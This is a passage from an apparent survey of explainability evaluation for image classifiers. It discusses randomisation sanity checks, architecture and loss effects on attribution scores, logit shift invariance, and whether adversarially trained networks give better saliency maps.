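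To reduce noise, their smooth version of the test averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing networks. Gradient methods did worse under this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains little of the gap, or averaging 50 copies leaves much of the noise. Averaging also turns the plain gradient into something close to SmoothGrad, so the test no longer evaluates quite the same method.

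Their efficient version avoids comparing two maps. It sorts a map's attributions into 100 bins by value and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomising the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network's map}) - \xi(\text{trained network's map})}{\xi(\text{trained network's map})}$$

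This score is based on the idea that a random network's map should be less orderly. Attributions generated by coin flips have about the same entropy every time, so they score close to zero instead of near the ideal. But the bins don't record where the attributions are. If a map moved from a dog to the sky but kept the same set of values, the score would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

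The version of the test affects how explanation methods rank. Guided Backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient version but below both in the original. Random maps rank lower than in the original, as they should, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one variant of LRP rank lower still in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances. The original was never the most reliable version in 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, though the differences were often smaller than one standard deviation.

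Recent studies have adopted only some of these lessons. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and instead reports the rank correlation of absolute values and a comparison of edge directions. This doesn't solve the noise problem, because uncorrelated maps also get the best possible rank correlation. Taking absolute values also discards the signs. LIME and KernelSHAP return the same value everywhere, because the fully randomised network no longer responds when regions of the input are hidden. The study counts their similarity as zero, which seems reasonable, since a blank map correctly describes a network that ignores its input.

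*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a more informative design to test explanations of a weather-forecasting network. It compares the trained network's maps with those of five random networks, the random networks' maps with each other, and the trained network's maps with the input. If the trained network's map resembles the random ones as closely as they resemble each other, the architecture or the input is a likely source of the similarity. The study shows the trained network's map alongside the most similar random map, which is the least favourable comparison. The results for Integrated Gradients were stable across 50 randomly chosen forecasts and the 50 with the largest errors. Random networks are a similar control for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to explain a network's internal units.

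### A minimum requirement

Defenders of the tests can reply that nobody should have used them to rank methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test "the bare minimum requirement" for an explanation method, and Adebayo and colleagues hoped to encourage better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Among the critics, Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation used for debugging should depend on the model, and Binder and colleagues recommend the weight test only as a yes-or-no check.

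As a yes-or-no check, the test rules out very little. The explanations from all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the model was randomised, so all ten pass. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's suspicion that the requirement is too weak to help choose between methods.

If a map is the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show what training changed on that kind of image, even if it is correct for both networks. The X-ray maps fail in this sense. The stronger claim that the method is independent of the model requires evidence, from more than one task, that the network's behaviour changed in a way the map should have shown.

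Passing the tests establishes even less. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both and still be uninformative, and random maps pass the weight test with nearly perfect scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, describes a complementary test by Kindermans and colleagues that changes the set-up without changing the model's behaviour, so the explanation should stay the same. Random maps would fail this test because they would change.

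## How do architecture and ordinary training choices change the results?

Researchers who compare explanations across models usually use networks that all classify well, rather than random networks. These networks still differ in depth, layer type or training loss, and those differences can change an explanation score as much as switching explanation methods.

Hesse and colleagues compared network designs with their single-patch deletion test. The test deletes one image patch at a time and checks whether an attribution map ranks the patches by how much the logit falls without them. They count a design as improving explanations if most attribution methods score higher on it. The accuracies below are for the networks after extra training on images with missing patches.

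| Network | Accuracy | Points lost without the most damaging patch | Single-patch scores, compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 27.1 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 23.0 | |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | 22.0 | Lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | 21.3 | Lower still |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 20.8 | Lower for almost all methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.1% | 25.8 | Higher for all methods |
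| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or bias terms | 73.3% | 25.2 | Higher still for almost all methods |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | 25.8 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 82.7% | 18.2 | Lower |

The last column gives only the direction of each change because Hesse and colleagues show these comparisons as graphs. Their appendix also gives ResNet-50 scores of 0.236 for the variant XGrad-CAM, the same as for Grad-CAM, and 0.213 for Grad-CAM++. A B-cos ResNet-50 produces its own maps, and its layers respond most strongly when the input is aligned with their weights. It scores 0.314, still far below BagNet-33. Depth, batch normalisation and bias terms had the same effects in VGG networks as in ResNets.

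The ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but the top method changed. XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM tend to lead on networks where scores are high, and Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline leads where they are low. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network. The top two methods on ResNet-50 are only 0.019 apart, so a small change could reverse their order. The study includes only one transformer, a plain one, so it doesn't contradict the low agreement between localisation rankings that Nishankar and colleagues found.

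### Which comparisons change only one thing?

The comparison of widths comes closest to changing only one property of the architecture. The wide ResNet-50 has the same number of layers and the same connections as the standard ResNet-50, but more channels. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use the same type of building block as ResNet-50 but repeat it more times. ResNet-18 uses a different block, with two layers instead of three, so going from 18 to 50 layers changes more than depth.

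Removing batch normalisation also removes bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. During training, batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the current batch. In the finished network these are fixed numbers, so the layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{s} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{s}\,x + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{s}\Big)$$

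Because the part in brackets is a bias term, Hesse and colleagues leave open whether the benefit comes from removing the normalisation or from removing some of the biases. Their network without batch normalisation also uses Fixup, a special way of setting the initial weights, so its training recipe differs as well.

Biases can make explanation methods disagree. For example, take $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at $x = (2, 2)$, where the output is 1. Both slopes are 1, so Input×Gradient gives $(2, 2)$, which adds up to 4 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, since the output rises only over the last quarter of the path. Without the bias of −3, the output is 4, both methods give $(2, 2)$, and setting either input to zero lowers the output by exactly 2.

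VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 differ in layer type, number of parameters, training recipe and accuracy. Some explanation methods also work differently on the two models. Grad-CAM needs a grid of feature maps, which a transformer doesn't have. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge adapted it by treating each output of a late attention block as if it still belonged to its original patch. This isn't guaranteed, because attention can bring in information from any other patch. A change in Grad-CAM's score may therefore come from the network or from the adaptation.

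Attention rollout has the opposite problem, because it needs attention weights and can't run on a convolutional network. It combines the attention matrices $A_L$ of successive layers by

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the connections that carry each patch past the attention layer. The map comes from the row for the class token, an extra input that collects information for the final decision. Comparing rollout between transformers is often impossible too, because many newer ones have no single class-token attention matrix covering the whole image.

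Smaller models give the researcher more control. *XAI-Units* compares a convolutional network of one million parameters with a transformer of about two million. Unlike the ImageNet comparison, it repeats training from scratch, using five seeds for each model and 3,000 synthetic images. When the background didn't predict the label, more than 90% of the convolutional network's attribution fell inside the target shape. The benchmark's developers suspect that the transformer's maps differ because it can attend to any patch from the start, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first.

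### Does accuracy come at a price?

Hesse and colleagues plot each network's best single-patch score against its accuracy and find a negative relation. They interpret this as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, in which explanation quality falls more per point of accuracy gained by making a network deeper than by making it wider.

Their accuracy figures suggest another possible reason. Except for BagNet-33, every network in the table that scores higher than the ResNet-50 loses more than 23 points of accuracy when its most damaging patch is missing, and every network that scores lower loses fewer. The more accurate networks may be better at using the rest of the image to make up for a missing patch. A lower score could then reflect redundant evidence, which the single-patch test misses, instead of a worse map. This remains a hypothesis, because accuracy lost is only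 a rough guide to how far the logit falls. BagNet-33 loses only 13 points yet has the highest score, but its output is nearly a sum over small regions, which makes its patches easy to rank anyway.

Most of the points on the graph are also versions of ResNet-50, and changing the design changes accuracy and explanation score together. Testing for a trade-off would require changing one while holding the other fixed. An experiment on training losses comes close to doing this.

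### The same predictions from different logits

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, froze image networks and retrained only the final classification layer. Their starting point was a gap between what a classifier predicts and what attribution methods usually explain. The last layer multiplies the network's features $a$ by a list of weights $w_k$ for each class, which gives the logits $z_k = w_k \cdot a$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

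$$p_c = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot a}}$$

Now add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Each logit grows by $v \cdot a$, and the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c + v)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k + v)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{v \cdot a}\, e^{w_c \cdot a}}{e^{v \cdot a}\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot a}} = p_c$$

Adding $v \cdot a$ to every logit leaves the predictions identical for every image but changes the gradient of the logit $z_c$ from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla(v \cdot a)$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for any function added to all the logits and concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

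Suppose a grid of four photographs shows a sheep in the first quarter and a bus in the second, and grass appears everywhere except behind the sheep. A filter responds to the grass with strength 3 in each of those three quarters. Adding 1 to every class's weight for this filter gives:

| Quantity explained | Contributions of the four quarters | Total | Share of positive attribution on the sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
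| "Sheep" logit, original weights | 4, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sheep" logit, shifted weights | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| "Bus" logit, original weights | −1, 4, −1, −1 | 1 | |
| "Bus" logit, shifted weights | −1, 7, 2, 2 | 10 | |
| Sheep minus bus, either version | 5, −5, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers on a real network that make the same predictions for every image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 65.7% in the grid pointing game with one and 11.9% with the other. An evenly spread map would score 25%. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives a similar demonstration. Adding the same term to every logit left the class probabilities unchanged but pulled Grad-CAM's heatmap away from a football. The term depended only on the top-left corner of the last feature maps.

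Each map correctly describes the "sheep" logit it explains, so the explanation method has not necessarily failed. In this linear example, both maps would score perfectly on the single-patch test, because deleting a quarter lowers each logit by exactly the amount its map shows. But the logit is the wrong quantity for explaining why the network chose "sheep" over the other classes.

### What training does to the shift

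Constructed pairs show how far apart two equivalent classifiers can be, but ordinary training doesn't pick among them at random. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the derivative with respect to a logit is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A step of gradient descent therefore changes $w_k$ in proportion to $(p_k - t_k)\,a$. Both the probabilities and the targets add up to 1, so the changes cancel across classes:

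$$\sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,a = (1 - 1)\,a = 0$$

With plain gradient descent, the average weight vector stays where it started, usually near zero, so training won't produce a large shared shift. Some optimisers don't keep the average fixed. A penalty on large weights would pull it closer to zero.

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with its own probability $\sigma(z_c) = 1/(1 + e^{-z_c})$:

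$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \Big[t_c \log \sigma(z_c) + (1 - t_c)\log\big(1 - \sigma(z_c)\big)\Big]$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes binary cross-entropy but not softmax cross-entropy. If a photograph of a bus adds 2 to the "sheep" logit and 8 to the "bus" logit, the 2 barely raises softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between logits. Binary cross-entropy penalises the 2 whatever the "bus" logit is. This matters for localisation scores that count only positive attributions, because they treat zero as the boundary between evidence for a class and everything else.

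### One frozen network, two losses

Gairola and colleagues trained the final layer with each loss on top of the same frozen ResNet-50. They repeated this for five kinds of pre-training. One network had learned from labelled images, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. DINO, BYOL and MoCo v2 are self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from images without labels. With LRP, the grid localisation scores were:

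| Pre-training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 9% | 32% | 23 |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | 32 |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 40 |

Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 75.5% to 75.6% for the supervised network and falling by 0.6 to 0.8 points for the three self-supervised ones. Localisation can evidently improve a great deal with almost no loss of accuracy. Replacing the linear layer with three B-cos layers raised both. For DINO with Integrated Gradients, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and localisation from 70% to 89%. Three ordinary layers also raised accuracy, but tended to lower localisation on the grids. These results show that the trade-off Hesse and colleagues describe isn't a general law, though they don't refute it, because it concerns a different score.

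Gairola and colleagues conclude that training the classification layer matters much more than the choice of pre-training, but the LRP scores don't support this. Among networks trained with the same loss, the scores range from 9% to 52% for one loss and from 32% to 92% for the other. Both ranges are wider than any gain from changing the loss. Their observation that no kind of pre-training is consistently best is better supported. With binary cross-entropy, BYOL has the lowest LRP score of the three self-supervised networks but the highest Integrated Gradients score (83%, against 70% for DINO and 69% for MoCo v2). The effect of pre-training therefore depends on the explanation method, and a study that used only one method would get a misleading ranking of the networks.

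### Where the gain disappears

Integrated Gradients and LIME also localised better with binary cross-entropy. Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks. On conventional networks with labelled pre-training, Grad-CAM's score rose from 16% to 42% and Input×Gradient's from 10% to 18%, but conventional networks with self-supervised pre-training showed no consistent gain. Gairola and colleagues attribute Input×Gradient's failure to noisy gradients. For Grad-CAM, they cite earlier work in which it focused on the background when applied to self-supervised networks.

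The Grad-CAM result fits poorly with the idea that a shared shift explains everything. The same-layer comparison showed that, on a ResNet, Grad-CAM's map depends directly on the class's weights in the final layer. If the new loss mainly removed a shift from those weights, Grad-CAM should benefit at least as much as methods that trace the output back through the whole network.

The effect is also weaker on other scores. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, training with binary cross-entropy raised the share of attribution inside the object's box in nine of twelve combinations of conventional network and method. When Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, LRP was the only method for which the conventional networks' predictions consistently stayed more stable. The large localisation gains are real, but they did not bring equally large gains in faithfulness.

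Attention rollout is an accidental control in the transformer results. Its formula uses only the attention matrices, which are frozen and don't depend on the final layer, so changing the loss shouldn't affect its score. Yet it gained 0.4 points on ViT-B/16 with labelled pre-training, 4.8 with DINO and 3.3 with MoCo v3. One transformer-specific method gained 15.7, 11.7 and 4.4 points on the same models. Perhaps the researchers used a version of rollout that also includes gradients. Or they may have tested the two losses on different grids, since grids usually contain photographs that the classifier is confident about. In that case, CausalX's similar gains (0.7, 5.3 and 3.8 points) could also come from the choice of grids.

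Researchers who download pretrained networks can easily overlook which loss was used to train them. Some recent training recipes for image classifiers use binary cross-entropy, while older ones typically used softmax cross-entropy. Researchers comparing an old convolutional network with a new transformer could therefore attribute an effect of the loss to the architecture.

### Explaining the probability

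Explaining the probability instead of the logit removes the shared shift. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive its gradient, which can be written as

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k\,\big(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k\big)$$

Each term is a difference between two classes, so anything common to all the logits cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM maps before the method discards their negative values.

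Hesse and colleagues found that nearly every method scored lower on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16 when it explained the probability rather than the logit, and they concluded that logits are preferable. But their test compares each map with drops in the logit, so it favours maps that explain the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret had warned about this kind of scoring and recommended always checking changes in probability or accuracy as well.

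Eriksson and colleagues show that comparisons of explanation methods depend on what is measured. They reproduced a study by Wang and Wang on nine networks, changing each pixel by at most 0.003 in the direction indicated by one of four gradient maps. The first map explained the logit, and the second subtracted the average of the other classes; both mainly raised the logit. The third map subtracted the strongest competing class, and the fourth subtracted all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities; both raised the probability and the accuracy.

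Advice conflicts on whether to explain a network's probabilities or its logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for Grad-CAM, because the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is very confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods in the Grad-CAM family do better with probabilities, and those related to Integrated Gradients do better with logits. A vanishing gradient shrinks the whole map by one factor, which leaves the order of the patches unchanged. It therefore can't explain the low scores for gradient maps in the single-patch test, unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent.

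### Explaining the difference between two classes

A more direct remedy is to explain $z_c - z_k$, the lead of one class over another. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) shows that with a linear final layer this equals $(w_c - w_k)\cdot a$, so a vector added to every class's weights cancels. The last row of the sheep example illustrates this. For two classifiers that differ only by such a shift, the effect disappears, provided the method subtracts the two maps before discarding negative values.

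Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove this for HiResCAM, which is Input×Gradient at the last convolutional layer. Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's map changes none of the probabilities and none of the differences $C_{ck}$ between class maps. The differences also determine the probability, through their sums over all positions $(i,j)$:

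$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_k \exp\big(-\sum_{i,j} C_{ck}(i,j)\big)}$$

Setpal and Liu's uniqueness result covers only shifts that all classes share. If the "sheep" map alone gains 1 in one position and loses 1 in another, the probabilities for that image stay the same but the difference map changes. They also say that a patch has no influence if all its differences are zero. That is true of a position in the last layer, but the same part of the photograph may still affect the decision through neighbouring positions.

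The choice of rival also affects the map. Eriksson and colleagues found that subtracting the average of all other classes gave nearly the same map as the logit alone, which they attributed to a tiny scaling factor. Another reason is that cross-entropy's updates cancel across classes, so the class weights already average close to zero. Subtracting an average therefore does little for a normally trained network, though it protects against a deliberate shift.

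Weighting the rivals by probability changes the maps much more. Eriksson and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the positive or only the negative regions of each Grad-CAM map, blurred the rest, and recorded how the network divided its probability between the top two species:

| Regions kept | Share of the top species (initially 0.71) | Share of the second species (initially 0.29) |
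|---|---|---|
| Positive, logit map | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Positive, weighted difference | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Negative, logit map | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Negative, weighted difference | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The weighted maps are clearly better at finding what separates the two species. With the logit map, keeping only the regions marked as evidence against the second species even raised that species' share from 0.29 to 0.40. This test measures the balance between two classes, so it favours difference maps, just as the single-patch test favours logit maps. That is appropriate if the user wants to know why the network preferred one bird to the other. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same idea to concepts instead of pixels, using Integrated Gradients to explain one class's lead over a chosen rival.

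*Beyond Softmax* (2025) instead adds a second final layer, trained with binary cross-entropy, beside the original one. The original layer still makes the prediction, and the map is computed from the new one. This avoids the shared shift without affecting accuracy, but the map then describes a layer that didn't make the prediction.

It is still unclear whether difference maps would close the gap between the two losses. Algebra alone can't answer this, because the two losses in the experiment by Gairola and colleagues produce final layers whose weights differ by more than a shared vector. A direct test would explain one class's lead over the same rival class for both layers, using the same grids. If the localisation scores then matched, the original gap would have come mainly from where each loss puts zero. If a gap remained, it would suggest that the two layers use different evidence from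 the same frozen network.

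## Do adversarially trained models have better explanations?

A standard network's gradient map usually looks like scattered speckle, while an adversarially trained network's map of the same photograph often traces the object. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) cites Tsipras and colleagues (2019) for the more plausible look of these maps. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) credits Etmann and colleagues (2019) with showing that the gradients of adversarially trained models align more closely with the input image. A map that resembles the photograph is easy to read, but the resemblance alone doesn't make it a better explanation, because an edge detector also produces such a map.

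### Looks, faithfulness and features

"Better explanations" can mean that the maps look better, that they describe the network more accurately, or that the network relies on features people recognise. Any of these can be true without the others. In the earlier example of the cow and the grass, training that made the network use only the cow would make its map look better but not more faithful, because the map that highlighted the grass was already correct.

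Adversarial training could also make gradient maps more faithful without changing which features the network uses. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient for a feature is close to zero even if the network relies on that feature, so gradient maps would be more accurate for a network whose output rises more evenly.

### Nine methods on twelve networks

The broadest test is *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, a 2022 study by Nourelahi and colleagues. They used nine explanation methods:

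- gradient methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP;
- activation maps: Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM;
- perturbation methods: LIME, RISE, Meaningful Perturbation and its successor, Extremal Perturbation.

The twelve networks included a standard and an adversarially trained version of each of five architectures. The other two were versions of ResNet-50 trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial images. The researchers scored the maps with the Pointing Game, Insertion, Deletion and box overlap, which is the share of maps whose box overlaps the object's box by more than half.

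They used 2,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly, and repeated the tests on 2,000 random images. They also tuned the perturbation methods for each network on 250 separate images, and the best settings depended on how the network was trained. As in the study by Bansal and colleagues, Meaningful Perturbation needed far fewer steps on the adversarially trained networks (10, compared with 400 or 500 on the standard ones). RISE worked best with masks 6 or 7 cells wide on the standard networks and 3 or 4 cells wide on the adversarially trained ones. Using the default settings for every network would have put the adversarially trained ones at a disadvantage.

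On both localisation scores, adversarially trained networks did significantly better with gradient methods, but not with activation maps or perturbation methods. On the random images, standard networks even did better with perturbation methods. Deletion favoured the adversarially trained networks for every group of methods, and Insertion favoured the standard ones. These are the averages over eight methods (without CAM, which doesn't run on every architecture) for the correctly classified images, with the standard network first in each cell:

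| Architecture | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Pointing Game | Box overlap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% → 40% | 0.79 → 0.41 | 78.0 → 77.5 | 43.8 → 41.8 | 0.58 → 0.33 | 0.074 → 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | 70% → 51% | 0.78 → 0.49 | 84.6 → 84.3 | 50.9 → 52.6 | 0.63 → 0.43 | 0.073 → 0.051 |
| ResNet-50 | 76% → 56% | 0.89 → 0.56 | 80.1 → 84.6 | 46.1 → 53.3 | 0.73 → 0.50 | 0.108 → 0.057 |
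| DenseNet-161 | 77% → 66% | 0.90 → 0.66 | 80.4 → 84.8 | 45.7 → 52.1 | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.135 → 0.054 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 72% → 50% | 0.87 → 0.41 | 83.4 → 83.6 | 50.3 → 50.7 | 0.61 → 0.34 | 0.086 → 0.034 |

Training, accuracy and confidence change together in every row, so no row isolates the effect of training at equal accuracy. The sample is small, at five pairs of networks, and only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 improve clearly on both localisation scores. The averages understate the gain for gradient methods because they include five methods that gain little or nothing.

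The choice of networks also affects the ranking of methods. Over the ten networks without AdvProp, the plain gradient beats LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Meaningful Perturbation on box overlap. Researchers usually rank it among the weakest methods, but they usually test it on standard networks, whereas half of these ten were adversarially trained. Grad-CAM and RISE rank highest overall, though Grad-CAM has its usual advantage of explaining only the last layers.

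The localisation result is the most informative one about which features the networks use. If adversarial training made networks rely more on objects, Grad-CAM and RISE maps should also have shifted towards the objects. Only the gradient maps improved, which suggests that training changed the gradients rather than the features the networks use. However, coarse methods may be unable to detect such a shift. RISE already hits the object in 91% of images, and no coarse map could show that a network had stopped using faint, scattered pixels. All these scores also assume that a correct map marks the object, which is false for networks that use the background.

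### Correcting for confidence

Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's mean confidence and its mean Deletion score. For single images, the correlation was 0.78 across ten networks and nine methods. A correlation is expected because the Deletion score averages the network's own probabilities.

The adversarially trained networks have both lower confidence and lower Deletion scores, so the correlation of 0.88 could come from the difference in training. But the pattern also holds among the five standard networks. On the correctly classified images, ranking these networks by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by Deletion score.

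Dividing each score by the network's mean confidence gives a rough correction:

| Architecture | Insertion ÷ confidence | Deletion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.094 → 0.073 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.094 → 0.104 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 → 0.89 | 0.121 → 0.102 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.87 → 0.88 | 0.150 → 0.082 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.099 → 0.083 |

After the correction, the adversarially trained network scores better on Insertion in all five pairs and on Deletion in four. The two scores contradicted each other on every pair before the correction, so confidence probably caused most of the contradiction. The remaining advantage could come from better maps, or from networks that recover their full confidence from fewer pixels regardless of which map is used to select them. The correction also divides one average by another, and it doesn't account for the range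 of scores that each network could reach.

The AdvProp networks allow a better check, because their accuracy and confidence almost match those of the standard ResNet-50:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence | Pointing Game | Box overlap | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.2% | 0.4% | 0.89 | 80.1 | 46.1 | 0.73 | 0.108 |
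| Both, one attack step | 77.3% | 69.0% | 0.91 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 0.78 | 0.112 |
| Both, five attack steps | 77.0% | 73.6% | 0.90 | 78.5 | 48.1 | 0.80 | 0.121 |
| Adversarial images | 56.3% | 36.1% | 0.56 | 84.6 | 53.3 | 0.50 | 0.057 |

When confidence is matched, the large Deletion advantage and the Insertion disadvantage both disappear. Box overlap still improves, but by 2 to 4 points instead of 7, and the Pointing Game improves for only one of the two networks. This suggests that some of the localisation gain remains after matching. However, the comparison has only one network per recipe, and AdvProp may affect gradients less than training on adversarial images alone. AdvProp's accuracy under attack is also surprisingly close to its ordinary accuracy, so the robustness of these networks should be checked with a stronger attack.

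### Training new networks on the selected pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, kept the explained network's confidence out of the score altogether. Their measure, DiffROAR, adapts the remove-and-retrain test:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent.
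3. Train new networks on each dataset and measure their accuracy.
4. Subtract one accuracy from the other:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

Random rankings score zero on average. If new networks reach 60% accuracy with the top-ranked pixels and 70% with the bottom-ranked ones, the score is −10 points, which means the gradient ranked the less useful pixels higher.

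Shah and colleagues tested fully connected and convolutional networks on four image datasets, with five runs for each combination of model and $k$. Gradients ranked the more useful pixels first much more consistently in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, where the ranking was sometimes bad. This is the strongest evidence that adversarial training improves more than a map's appearance. But their test, DiffROAR, shares ROAR's weaknesses, and leakage through the mask's shape may favour adversarially trained networks, since their maps trace objects more often.

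Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a square with two diagonals. The digit determines the class, and the square pattern is the same for every class. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

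Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' error feature leakage, because the gradient also marks places where other images have their digit. They prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. A small example shows how it can arise. Let $a$ and $b$ measure the evidence for a digit in the upper and lower blocks, and compare

$$f_{\text{standard}} = a + b, \qquad f_{\text{adversarial}} = \text{ReLU}(a - 1) + \text{ReLU}(b - 1)$$

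An image with the digit on top has $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. The standard model's slopes are $(1, 1)$, so its gradient marks the empty block as strongly as the digit. The other model's output depends on a block only when the block has more than 1 unit of evidence, so its slopes are $(1, 0)$. If an attacker adds 0.9 units of false evidence to the empty block, the standard model's output changes by 0.9 and the other model's output doesn't change. Adversarial training would therefore favour the threshold.

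Both gradients are correct as slopes, but only $(1, 0)$ also shows which block determined the output for this image, which is probably what a user wants to know. In this sense, adversarial training can make the gradient a better explanation without changing the method.

### Networks trained with noise

Nielsen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, but they did not adversarially train any of their robust networks. They compared a standard ResNet-18 with both a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions, and a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, using CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets.

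Their measure, EvalAttAI, adds a scaled copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image instead of deleting pixels:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random noise. Across six methods and four datasets, neither kind of robust network had a consistent advantage. The Bayesian network did better when explained with the plain gradient, the best-performing method overall.

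Noise training gave no advantage on the medical images, and accuracy can't explain this, because the standard and noise-trained networks were almost equally accurate there (85% and 86%, 73% and 73%, and 92% and 93%). But the measure puts robust networks at a disadvantage. EvalAttAI divides a network's accuracy with the map by its accuracy with random noise, and a lower score is better. For example, if the map lowers a standard network's accuracy to 30% and noise lowers it to 60%, the score is 0.5. If the figures for a robust network are 60% and 80%, its score is 0.75. The robust network scores worse because it resists small changes, even if its map is equally good. The result is a reason not to assume that every kind of robustness improves explanations, but it provides little evidence about adversarial training.

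The study also shows that confidence isn't the only reason Insertion and Deletion disagree. Grad-CAM ranked first of six methods on Insertion and last on Deletion for the same standard ResNet-18, even though the model's confidence was the same for every method.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared three networks on each of three datasets: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. All scores come from 1,000 test images that the three networks classified correctly. For faithfulness, they used ROAD, which fills deleted pixels from their neighbours:

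| Dataset and method | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
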